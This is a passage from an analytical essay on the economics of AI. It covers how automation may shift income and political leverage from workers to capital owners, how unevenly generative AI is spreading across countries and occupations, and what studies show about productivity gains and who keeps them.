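The record is fairly reassuring for established democracies, but an oil state is a mild version of what AI could produce. It still needs people as soldiers, clerks and doctors, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Norwegians have also kept their leverage, since most of them work and most of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income its people did not work for, but no country has yet shown that a democracy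 can last when it hardly needs its people's work.

### How workers can gain from machines

Until now, accumulating machines has mostly made workers more valuable. Economists explain this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is 2.

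The same number determines who gains when capital accumulates. Write K for the amount of capital, L for the amount of labour and σ (sigma) for the elasticity. When firms pay each the value of what it adds to output:

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here c is a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so owners' share falls as capital grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 10 percent more capital per worker lowers the return on capital, relative to wages, by almost 20 percent, so owners lose more from the lower return than they gain from the extra capital. If σ is above 1, the return falls more slowly than the quantity of capital rises, and owners' share grows.

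*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates the case below 1 with two examples. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. If the owners of a desert's oases dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that they earn less than before.

The table starts with an economy in which workers receive 60 and owners 40, then increases capital a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. The last column shows the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working, a rough measure of workers' leverage.

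| Elasticity | Workers' income | Owners' income | Workers' share | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 164 | 1 | 99% | All of it |
| 1 | 379 | 252 | 60% | All of it |
| 2 | 276 | 1,840 | 13% | 24% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 60 | 4,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With an elasticity of 2, workers' pay more than quadruples while their share falls from 60 to 13 percent. This leaves them materially better off but much easier to ignore, because a general strike after the boom would cost the economy only 24 percent of its output, compared with 84 percent before it.

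Extra capital never lowers wages in this simple model, but it can when AI competes with workers for other resources, such as buildings and ordinary machines. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI and ordinary capital as separate inputs. In that model, adding AI reduces workers' share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers wages only when it exceeds about 3. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages there approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If the computing needed for an hour of bookkeeping costs $2, a bookkeeper can't charge much more than that.

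Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are mostly below 1 for past technology. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after the paper corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print striking results) and two weaknesses of method. An elasticity below 1 helps explain why wages have risen with investment for so long. These estimates are a poor guide to AI, because nearly all the machines in those studies needed people to run them.

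### An economy that runs on capital

In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it, because rich people save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when production needed both capital and labour, but will be right about a future in which capital can produce without labour.

Trammell and Patel assume full automation, meaning that capital is abundant and every good and service has a machine-made version or a close substitute for one. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but nothing important would depend on their work. Owners of capital would then receive nearly all income. The two also assume that rich people keep saving more and investing better than others, that no shock breaks up their fortunes, and that governments do little to redistribute.

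People's incomes would then depend almost entirely on what they own, and few people own much. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Poorer families with wealth often hold it in a house, which would earn little from automation. The Gini scale measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The highest figure on record for a country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the figure could reach 0.95 and then keep rising.

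Their remedy is a steep tax on capital, set by international agreement because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much as the other after about a decade. At 100 percent, which very fast growth might bring, this takes no more than a year.

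Unlike Drago and Laine, Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's value. Redistribution might even become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. Power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and new technology may spread that ability widely. Trammell and Patel compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work and now have to get at the gym.

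### Would the owners be human, and would they pay?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that owners' share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. That would require either perfect substitution or capital that grows forever. Capital keeps growing only if the next machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward the saver for waiting. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, no matter how many already exist. Owners' share might therefore stop at 70 or 80 percent, and by the reasoning in the table, workers would still have some leverage.

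Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax and the government takes half of the return, they will fund only machines that earn at least 8 percent. Firms then buy fewer machines, and wages fall. This is a serious objection during the transition, when most people still live on wages. It matters much less in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where there is hardly any wage income to lose. They accept that the tax would slow growth there.

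Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that extreme inequality follows from the premises of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, but thinks the essay leaves the most doubtful ones unstated. One is that people will go on owning the capital, even though AI systems would be better at investing it and might acquire property of their own. Others are that courts will enforce human property claims of any size indefinitely, and that a government will be able to collect the tax. If voters did keep control, Mowshowitz would expect them to redistribute wealth on a huge scale, and a very small tax on such a rich economy would keep everyone comfortable. If they lost control, whoever had taken it would decide. On this view, the distribution of wealth among people matters less than who has control.

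Kulveit, commenting on the essay, disputes its account of where power would come from. Ordinary people might be able to make biological weapons, but those harm human beings far more than a state that runs on machines. The threat would also give a government a reason to want fewer people, or to watch them more closely. Kulveit thinks people's power over the state has several sources, including their work as officials and soldiers, the possibility of revolt, and elections, and that AI would weaken all of them at about the same time. The objection to the weapons argument is convincing. The claim that all these sources would weaken together is a forecast, and governments could slow the process by keeping people as officials and soldiers.

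The blogger Scott Alexander is more hopeful about voters. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that people who reject wealth taxes today, when they believe the rich drive growth, may feel differently about immortal plutocrats who do nothing. He thinks this is fairly likely. He also thinks elections could still count, because the government might control powerful AI systems itself or, if it did not, AI might be spread among so many rivals that no group could overthrow the government.

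### Pensioners have little leverage at work

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set out the leverage argument and then suggest it may be too fatalistic. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever a person can.) Industrialisation did bring workers together in cities and spread literacy, which made it easier for them to strike for the vote. Yet almost every developed country now pays large sums to people whose labour employers value little, including the destitute, disabled people and, above all, the elderly.

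Payments to people who have no power over the source of the money could last if the rich enforced taxes on one another. When one rich person evades tax, the others in effect punish the evader together, because their taxes pay for the courts that make the evader pay. Each of them pays because the rest would do the same to anyone who refused. The recipients don't need to be able to threaten the rich or produce anything.

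Support for the elderly is limited evidence that people without power would keep their share. The elderly vote, many own property, and they can say that they paid into the system. Workers who support pensions are also protecting their own future, since most expect to be old. Severely disabled people who have never worked, and who can rarely organise politically, are a better test, and rich democracies support them too. However, all these payments come from societies that still need most adults to work. They show that a state will support a minority whose work it does not need, which is much less demanding than supporting nearly everyone.

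Trammell and Ho acknowledge the appeal of a stronger guarantee. They note that, by the same reasoning, rich people could keep everyone else comfortable through voluntary gifts alone, each giving because the others did, but a single shock or a renegotiation among the donors could end the arrangement. They know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts. Alexander comes close to doing so, half in jest, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He tells readers who fear rule by AI billionaires that they would be fine even then, and mentions that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth.

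Some people would rather give citizens shares in AI companies than cash, partly because they worry about lost leverage. Shares would give citizens some control over the source of their income, but shares also depend on a government that protects ordinary shareholders.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions under AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine think a version of it will happen by default. Both sides expect pensions to arrive next month, so current payments can't show which of them is right. Changes in how much a government needs its people would be more informative.

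The economic half of the dispute is easier to check. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, labour's share should fall in industries that invest heavily in AI, and fall further as they invest more. If people remain necessary for some important tasks, the fall should stop or reverse. Wages alone would be a misleading measure, because in the table workers' pay rises while their leverage shrinks.

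The best test of the political half would be long-established democracies whose revenue moves from wages to AI profits. Autocracies that neglected their people would fit both views, since neither predicts strong protection there. If the leverage argument is right, spending on schools and disability benefits should grow more slowly than national income, even though governments can more easily afford it. If Trammell and Ho are right, it should keep pace. Support for people who will never work and seldom vote would be the most informative measure, because neither their taxes nor their votes can explain it.

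Recoveries from crises would also help show whether benefit cuts come from hardship or from lost leverage, since governments of all kinds cut benefits when money is short. Voters should be able to restore the money afterwards if hardship was the cause. If people have lost leverage, each crisis should leave them with less than the one before.

None of these tests offers much warning, because spending may change only after people have lost the power to defend it. The automation of police forces and armies could be an earlier sign. A government that no longer needed people to enforce its orders would have one less reason to keep the public content, even if most people still had jobs.

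## Is AI spreading more evenly than earlier technologies did?

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) starts by observing that past technological revolutions left much of the developing world behind. People in poorer countries have taken up AI much sooner than they took up the internet, but they still use it less than people in rich countries do, and mostly for a narrower range of tasks.

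### Arriving late and using little

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri asked why incomes in rich and poor countries moved so far apart over two centuries, even though modern technologies eventually reached almost everywhere. They collected data on 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet. For each technology in each country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is the delay between the technology's invention and its arrival, and the intensity of use, which is how much people there use it once it has arrived.

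Figures for a single year can't show whether a country adopted a technology late or uses it less intensively. Suppose a rich country has 40 tractors per 1,000 farm workers in 1950 and 80 in 1970. A country that is twenty years behind but otherwise identical has 40 in 1970 and will have 80 in 1990. A country that started when the rich one did but uses tractors half as intensively also has 40 in 1970, and it may never catch up. Comin and Mestieri therefore used the shape of the whole curve to distinguish these cases. Use grows fastest in the early years and then slows, so a country whose use is still growing quickly probably started late.

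Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the delay before a new technology reaches poor countries has shrunk towards the delay in rich ones. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while the internet took less than a decade. But once a technology arrived, rich countries used it more intensively than poor ones, and this gap was wider for newer technologies than for older ones. In their model, the two trends together account for about 80 percent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

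I would treat the 80 percent as a rough upper figure, because people also buy less electricity and fewer phones when they are poor. Comin and Mestieri adjust for this, but the adjustment depends on their assumption about how strongly demand rises with income. The divergence in intensity is easier to observe directly, and it matters a great deal for AI. Chatbots run over existing networks and phones, so people in most countries could open ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. With such a short lag, a country would fall behind mainly by using AI less intensively.

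### Electricity, phones and the internet

About 92 percent of the world's people had electricity at home in 2023, and around 670 million did not, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. But someone whose supply runs a light bulb and a phone charger counts as connected. The average American uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the average Nigerian fewer than 200.

Mobile phones spread faster than electricity because a few masts can serve a district that no cable reaches. Lack of coverage is now seldom the obstacle. The GSMA, the phone operators' trade body, estimated in 2025 that 3.1 billion people lived within range of mobile broadband but did not use it on a phone of their own, about ten times as many as lived out of range. The cost of a handset, weak reading skills and a lack of useful content in their language keep many of them away.

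The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In high-income countries 94 percent of people were online, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries also used nearly eight times as much mobile data each as those in low-income countries. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. This figure is probably larger than the ITU's because taking part also requires electricity, a suitable device and some skill.

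### Free courses, unequal results

Online university courses were an early test of whether free access would equalise results. From 2012, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities offered whole courses free to anyone with an internet connection. Many people hoped that a gifted teenager in a poor town would have a similar chance to one at an expensive school.

John Hansen and Justin Reich examined 68 of the Harvard and MIT courses in a 2015 *Science* article. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. Among people who signed up, those from better-off backgrounds were more likely to earn a certificate. Both differences were larger among teenagers and young adults, who had the most to gain.

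Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente later looked at the two universities' courses up to 2018. About half of those who registered never opened the material, only about 3 percent finished in the final year, and most learners came from highly developed countries. Some people surely got what they wanted from a single lecture, so completion rates understate the benefit. Still, even a free course requires time, a quiet room, earlier schooling and usually good English, and richer people have more of all of these.

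AI might do better than recorded lectures because it can answer in the learner's own language and start from what the learner knows. But users still have to know what to ask and when to doubt the answer, so the learners who had an advantage with recorded lectures may keep some of it with AI.

### How many people use generative AI?

Microsoft has the widest count, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in a given period. It groups countries into a Global North of wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, Japan and New Zealand, and a Global South that includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the figures for 2025, and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) gives those for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures, which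 Microsoft published in September 2026, are cited here from a report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

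Microsoft stresses that the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio in the last column has hardly changed, and in the most recent quarter use grew slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2 percent of its earlier level compared with 4.7 percent in the North. Whether AI seems to be leaving poor countries behind therefore depends on whether one looks at the percentage-point gap or the latest growth rates.

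The internet is a fairer comparison. In 2005, about 16 percent of the world's people were online, roughly the level of AI use today. The ITU put the share at 51 percent in developed countries and 8 percent in developing ones, a ratio of more than six to one. Measured by how many people have used it at all, AI is spreading far more evenly than the internet did at the same stage, partly because AI can reach people over the existing internet.

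The world average for the second quarter was 18.8 percent, which implies that about four fifths of working-age people live in the Global South. If so, roughly two thirds of the world's AI users live there, even though a much smaller share of people there use AI.

Averages for such large groups hide wide differences between countries. Microsoft's second-quarter figures put AI use among working-age people at 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 percent in Singapore and 13.4 percent in Thailand. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, ranked only 21st, at 33.0 percent, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

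Price also affects who uses AI. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that needed no credit card, and Microsoft estimates that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Free access was only part of the reason, because partnerships with firms such as Huawei also helped promote it there.

### How much do they use it?

Microsoft counts a student who asked a chatbot one question in April and a programmer who worked with one every day as one user each. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring how heavily people use AI, because it tracks the number of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, relative to the working-age population.

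In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude use was becoming less evenly spread across countries. The 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48 percent of the population-adjusted total in February 2026, up from 45 percent. If people used Claude equally everywhere, any 20 of the more than 100 countries counted would account for less than a fifth of that total.

Within the United States, by contrast, use became more even. The five states with the heaviest use per person accounted for 30 percent of the total in August 2025 and 24 percent in February 2026. But the convergence is slowing. Anthropic had estimated that states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, and it now expects that to take five to nine. American states share a language, a currency and similar internet connections, so they may show how a gap in AI use changes when existing differences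 between places are small.

An early start may also bring lasting advantages. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about four percentage points more often than newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for differences in task, model, country and type of use. If people learn by practice, countries that began early will get more out of each hour of use. Anthropic also notes that people who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it by then, which would overstate how much the remaining long-term users had learned. The result also calls for caution because Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded.

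### A dispute over the index

In the January 2026 edition of the index, a 1 percent higher GDP per person was associated with about 0.7 percent more use of Claude per person across all countries, and the *Financial Times* ran a headline about the risk of deeper inequality.

*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) challenges the calculation and the headline. It divides the countries into three income groups and removes the Seychelles, whose very high use probably reflects people elsewhere routing their connections through it. Among the 37 remaining middle-income countries, income explains only about 17 percent of the variation in use, and the 0.7 falls to 0.44.

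Some of that was bound to happen, because countries in one income group have similar incomes, so income can't explain much of the difference between them. Height likewise explains less about success at basketball among professionals than among the general public. The fall from 0.7 to 0.44 is more informative, because narrowing the range of incomes should not by itself flatten the relationship, but an estimate from 37 countries is imprecise.

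The critique is more convincing about the limits of the data, which cover only consumers' use of one company's chatbot, Claude. People in some countries may prefer ChatGPT. The data also include no estimates of wages, output or growth, so they can't show that living standards will diverge. However, the critique's own check on growth in use gives little sign of convergence. Between August and November 2025, median use of Claude grew by 26 percent in high-income countries, 22 percent in low-income countries and 14 percent in middle-income ones.

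By contrast, a 2025 study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and academic economists found that by May of that year, use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Fast growth is easier from a low base, but the difference still suggests that Claude, which many people use for programming, may not represent the whole market.

### Gender, education and language

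The gap between men and women narrowed quickly. Nicholas Otis and colleagues combined 18 studies in 2024 and found that women's odds of using generative AI were about a fifth lower than men's. The OpenAI study guessed users' gender from their first names. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, about 80 percent of its active users had typically male names, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half had typically female names. Guessing from names is crude, but it is unlikely to explain so large a change by itself. A count of ChatGPT users also leaves out everyone who is offline, and the ITU estimates that about 71 percent of women and 77 percent of men worldwide were online in 2025.

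AI use still varies widely with education. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 18 percent of American adults with no more than a high-school diploma had ever used ChatGPT, compared with about half of those with a university degree. Among users, university graduates sent a larger share of their messages for work. These figures are more than a year old and use has grown since, though probably not by enough to close a gap that large.

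Language may be the barrier that AI companies can do most about. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after it adjusts for GDP and internet access. South Korea is an example of how use can grow when models improve. On a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Use in South Korea rose from 25.9 percent of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later.

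Around the same time, the South Korean government put AI into schools and public services, and cartoon-style pictures made with ChatGPT became a craze there. Korean also has a great deal of digital text, unlike the main languages of Malawi. Microsoft expects use to grow as models cover more languages. That is plausible, but a better model alone would not help a farmer without a smartphone.

### Which workers save the time?

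A country can have many users while only its best-paid workers benefit. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used the Anthropic data to build an AI concentration index, which measures how far the time saved by AI is tilted towards a country's higher-paid occupations. They matched each conversation with Claude to an occupation and multiplied it by an estimate of the hours saved. They then ranked nine broad occupational groups from lowest-paid to highest-paid. The index is:

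ACI = (2/μ) × the sum over occupations of g × (R − ½) × e

Here g is an occupation's share of all the hours saved, and e is its share of employment. R is its position in the pay ranking, measured at the middle of the group, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The average μ is the sum of g × e. Occupations in the lower half of the ranking lower the index, and those in the upper half raise it. The index can range from −1 to 1, and zero means no tilt toward higher- or lower-paid occupations.

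Fan and Nguyen work through a country with three occupations, each employing a third of workers.

| Occupation | Position on pay ladder (R) | Share of hours saved (g) | g × (R − ½) × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food service | 1/6 | 0.10 | −0.011 |
| Administration | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Software | 5/6 | 0.70 | 0.078 |

The last column adds up to 0.067. The average μ is a third, so 2/μ is 6, and the index is 0.4.

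In February 2026 the index was 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that AI's gains are spread fairly broadly in the United States, while in Tanzania almost all of them go to a small group of professionals. Fewer than one in twenty Tanzanian workers has a professional job, and farmers, labourers and shop workers hardly appear in the data.

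Professionals hold 23 percent of American jobs and account for 84 percent of the hours saved. If they had accounted for all the hours saved, the American index would still have been only 0.53, because they are a large group and managers earn more. Much of the difference between 0.49 and 0.98 comes from the United States having many more professionals. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that AI has reached American cleaners and shop assistants.

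The formula also counts large occupations too heavily, because it multiplies each group's size by g, the group's total, whereas the health-economics index it comes from uses the group's average per person. Using hours saved per worker instead would put the United States at about 0.44, by my calculation from the paper's figures. This correction would make little difference in countries where one group gets nearly everything, so it would not change the ranking of the United States and Tanzania.

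### Is the tilt getting smaller?

The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 between November 2025 and February 2026. In the second period, it rose in roughly a fifth of countries. It did not change in about a third, because all of their usable conversations fell into a single occupational group.

This is encouraging, and it fits the usual pattern in which specialists take up a technology first and everyone else follows. But three months is a short time, and school holidays affected the February data. Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The classification treats help with coursework as teachers' work, which is professional, so fewer homework questions could lower the index even if no cleaners or clerks started using AI. Fan and Nguyen also note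 that the trend may partly reflect Claude gaining more varied users, some of whom may have come from other chatbots.

They also looked for what predicts a falling index. Having English as an official language did, but income and an IMF measure of how ready a country's rules are for AI did not. They suggest that models learn a country's laws, school curricula and business practices better when the documents are in English. But the effect is tiny. The index fell by about 0.004 more every three months in countries with English as an official language, on a scale where the United States and Tanzania are 0.49 apart. These countries often have other things in common, such as British-style legal systems and call-centre industries, so the training-data explanation remains a guess.

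Fan and Nguyen contrast AI with the internet and mobile phones, which spread across a wide range of occupations. But AI is at a much earlier stage, and the first mobile phones were also used mostly by well-paid people. Comparing AI with phones in their fourth year would be more useful, but there are no records of what people said on them.

### What the saved time is worth

Fan and Nguyen use the same data to estimate the value of the time AI saves. For each task, they multiply the number of conversations by the hours saved per conversation and by the hourly wage of the people who normally do the work.

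In the paper's example, modifying existing software accounts for about 34 million conversations a week across all AI systems, each saving an estimated 3.24 hours. At $50.89 an hour, the average American wage in computing, that time is worth $5.6 billion a week, or about $293 billion a year. Adding up all tasks in 86 countries, at each country's own wages, gives $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP.

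High-income countries account for 96 percent of that total. This is partly because the method counts an hour that AI saves a Ugandan teacher as a small fraction of an hour it saves a Norwegian teacher, however useful the hour is to the pupils. Dividing by GDP removes much of this effect, but the gap remains very large, with savings worth 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income countries.

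The total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Claude estimated the hours saved, and nobody timed the work. Fan and Nguyen had to guess how many conversations people have with all AI systems from estimates of Claude's web traffic and market share, and other reasonable guesses put the total anywhere from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The total also measures the value of time saved rather than money earned, and it doesn't show whether workers or their employers keep that value.

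### What company records leave out

Microsoft bases its figures on usage data from its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. In countries where most people go online only by phone, and few of those phones run Microsoft products, the figures depend heavily on these adjustments. Any company's records may miscount people who share a phone or farmers who call an advice line that uses AI.

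Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so its data exclude a country with more than a sixth of the world's people. To protect privacy, it also withholds tasks that only a few people in a country have asked about. In the February sample, about 29 percent of conversations had no usable task at the country level, compared with 3 percent at the global level. Fan and Nguyen assume that the missing conversations resemble the rest. But in a small country, the tasks common enough to be reported are likely to be programming and study, while those withheld might include a mechanic's question about an engine. This could make AI use in poor countries look more concentrated in a few tasks than it is.

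Leaving out businesses that build AI into their own software creates an error in the opposite direction. About half of their AI traffic is computing work, so including it would probably strengthen the tilt towards well-paid jobs.

Usage records don't measure whether anyone's life improved, which is what inclusion means. They would count someone who spent an evening failing to get a useful answer as a user, but would leave out villagers who have cleaner water because of AI and never used it themselves.

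### Will the gap close by itself?

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once nearly everyone has them. If two countries follow the same curve at different times, the gap in adoption between them widens and then closes even if no one intervenes.

Suppose the share of people using AI in year t is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8 × (t − m))), where m is the year in which half the population uses it. The leading country reaches half in year 5 and the follower in year 8. The last column shows a second follower that also starts three years late but never gets above 50 percent, for example because half its people lack an internet connection.

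| Year | Leader | Follower on the same curve, three years later | Gap in points | Gap in points if the follower stops at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 42 | 46 |
| 8 | 92% | 50% | 42 | 67 |
| 10 | 98% | 83% | 15 | 57 |
| 13 | 100% | 98% | 2 | 51 |

A conference delegate in year 5 would see that the gap had nearly tripled in two years and might reasonably call it a crisis. The gap would be back to 15 points by year 10 in the first case but would never fall below about 50 in the second. Yet the two cases look almost the same in years 3 and 5, when governments would have to decide whether to act.

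Microsoft's figures are too early to show whether the Global South will catch up or level off at a lower rate of adoption. The South gained 3.1 points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take about four and a half years to reach the North's current level. If AI follows the same curve everywhere, adoption in the South would speed up well before then. But the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists obstacles such as weak electricity, poor connections and a shortage of skills, which give reason to expect adoption to level off lower. In low-income countries, where 23 percent of people are online, internet access already limits adoption, and that limit will rise only as fast as connections, devices and skills spread.

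A country could catch up in the share of people who use AI but remain far behind in how intensively it uses the technology, as most countries did with electricity. If 80 percent of Tanzanians and 80 percent of Americans used AI, but Tanzanians mostly checked football scores on a free app while American companies ran AI systems all day, the two countries would be equal by Microsoft's measure.

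## When people use AI, who keeps the gains?

An American company that runs AI systems all day may save a great deal of labour without raising its staff's pay. The saving can go to workers as higher pay or shorter hours, to owners as profit, or to customers as lower prices.

Imagine a firm where ten accountants earn $80,000 each and prepare 4,000 tax returns a year, which the firm sells for $250 apiece. Rent and other costs come to $100,000, leaving a profit of $100,000. An AI system that costs almost nothing then cuts the time each return takes by a fifth. Eight people can now do the work of ten, which frees $160,000 a year.

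| Where the $160,000 goes | Accountants | Pay | Working week | Price of a return | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $80,000 | 5 days | $250 | $100,000 |
| Profit | 8 | $80,000 | 5 days | $250 | $260,000 |
| Wages | 8 | $100,000 | 5 days | $250 | $100,000 |
| Prices | 8 | $80,000 | 5 days | $210 | $100,000 |
| Shorter hours | 10 | $80,000 | 4 days | $250 | $100,000 |

Two of the ten accountants lose their jobs unless everyone works less or the firm finds more customers. To keep all ten busy, it would have to sell a quarter more returns after cutting its price by 16 percent. If only one firm has the AI system, it can keep the saving as profit. Once its rivals have the system too, the firms will probably undercut one another until most of the saving reaches customers.

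### Weaker workers gain most on well-defined tasks

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, according to Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Newer and less skilled agents improved most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work sometimes fell a little.

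A likely reason is that the software had learned from past chats and passed the habits of good agents on to everyone else. The best agents' chats were therefore valuable to the company long after they ended, but an ordinary wage does not pay agents for that later value.

In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals wrote a short report or analysis unaided and then a second one, which some of them wrote with ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the quality of the work by 18 percent, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). People who had done worst on the first assignment improved most. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sees such results as a sign that AI could spread abilities that once required an expensive education.

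A newer study partly confirms this. In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company Alibaba randomly gave some of its customer-service agents an AI assistant for chats about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. Agents could use its suggestions, edit them or ignore them. On average, those with the assistant finished chats faster and received better ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem, so the assistant didn't help agents solve more problems.

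The weakest agents again gained most. The fifth of agents with the best ratings before the experiment did worse with the assistant, with lower ratings and more customers returning. Agents on this platform handle several chats at once, and the assistant led top performers to spend longer away from each one. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted routines that already worked well. The gap in ratings between agents narrowed, but partly because the best agents got worse. Alibaba built the assistant in 2023, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger systems.

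### Open-ended problems favour people with good judgement

A trial in Kenya produced the opposite pattern. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners for five months and gave a random selection of them an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4. The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been struggling did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

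Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose different pieces of it to follow. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise sales might be told to cut prices, advertise or stock something new. Each of these is sensible in general but could ruin a particular shop.

As the previous section explained, people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded with it more often than newer users. Anthropic found that these users were less likely to leave Claude to do a task alone and more likely to work through several drafts with it. They also chose harder tasks. However, people who are good at using software may have signed up sooner, which could explain the difference.

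These results are compatible if AI helps weak performers most on tasks where it can supply an answer that somebody has already worked out, and strong performers most on tasks where the user has to judge the answer. None of the four studies compared the two types of task directly. Better models may take over more of the judging, which could help the struggling shopkeeper or let a chain store with the same software replace her.

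Even where AI makes workers' output more equal, it may not raise the pay of weaker workers. If a beginner with an AI assistant can do what used to take an expert, the employer has less reason to pay extra for expertise. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators got less work and earned less after these tools came out. A strong record didn't protect them, and Marciniak notes that some top freelancers seem to have lost the most. Their clients gained by doing the work themselves or getting it done more cheaply.

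### Has pay risen in Denmark?

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, because researchers there can match survey answers to official records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 people in late 2024 across 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountancy, teaching and software development.

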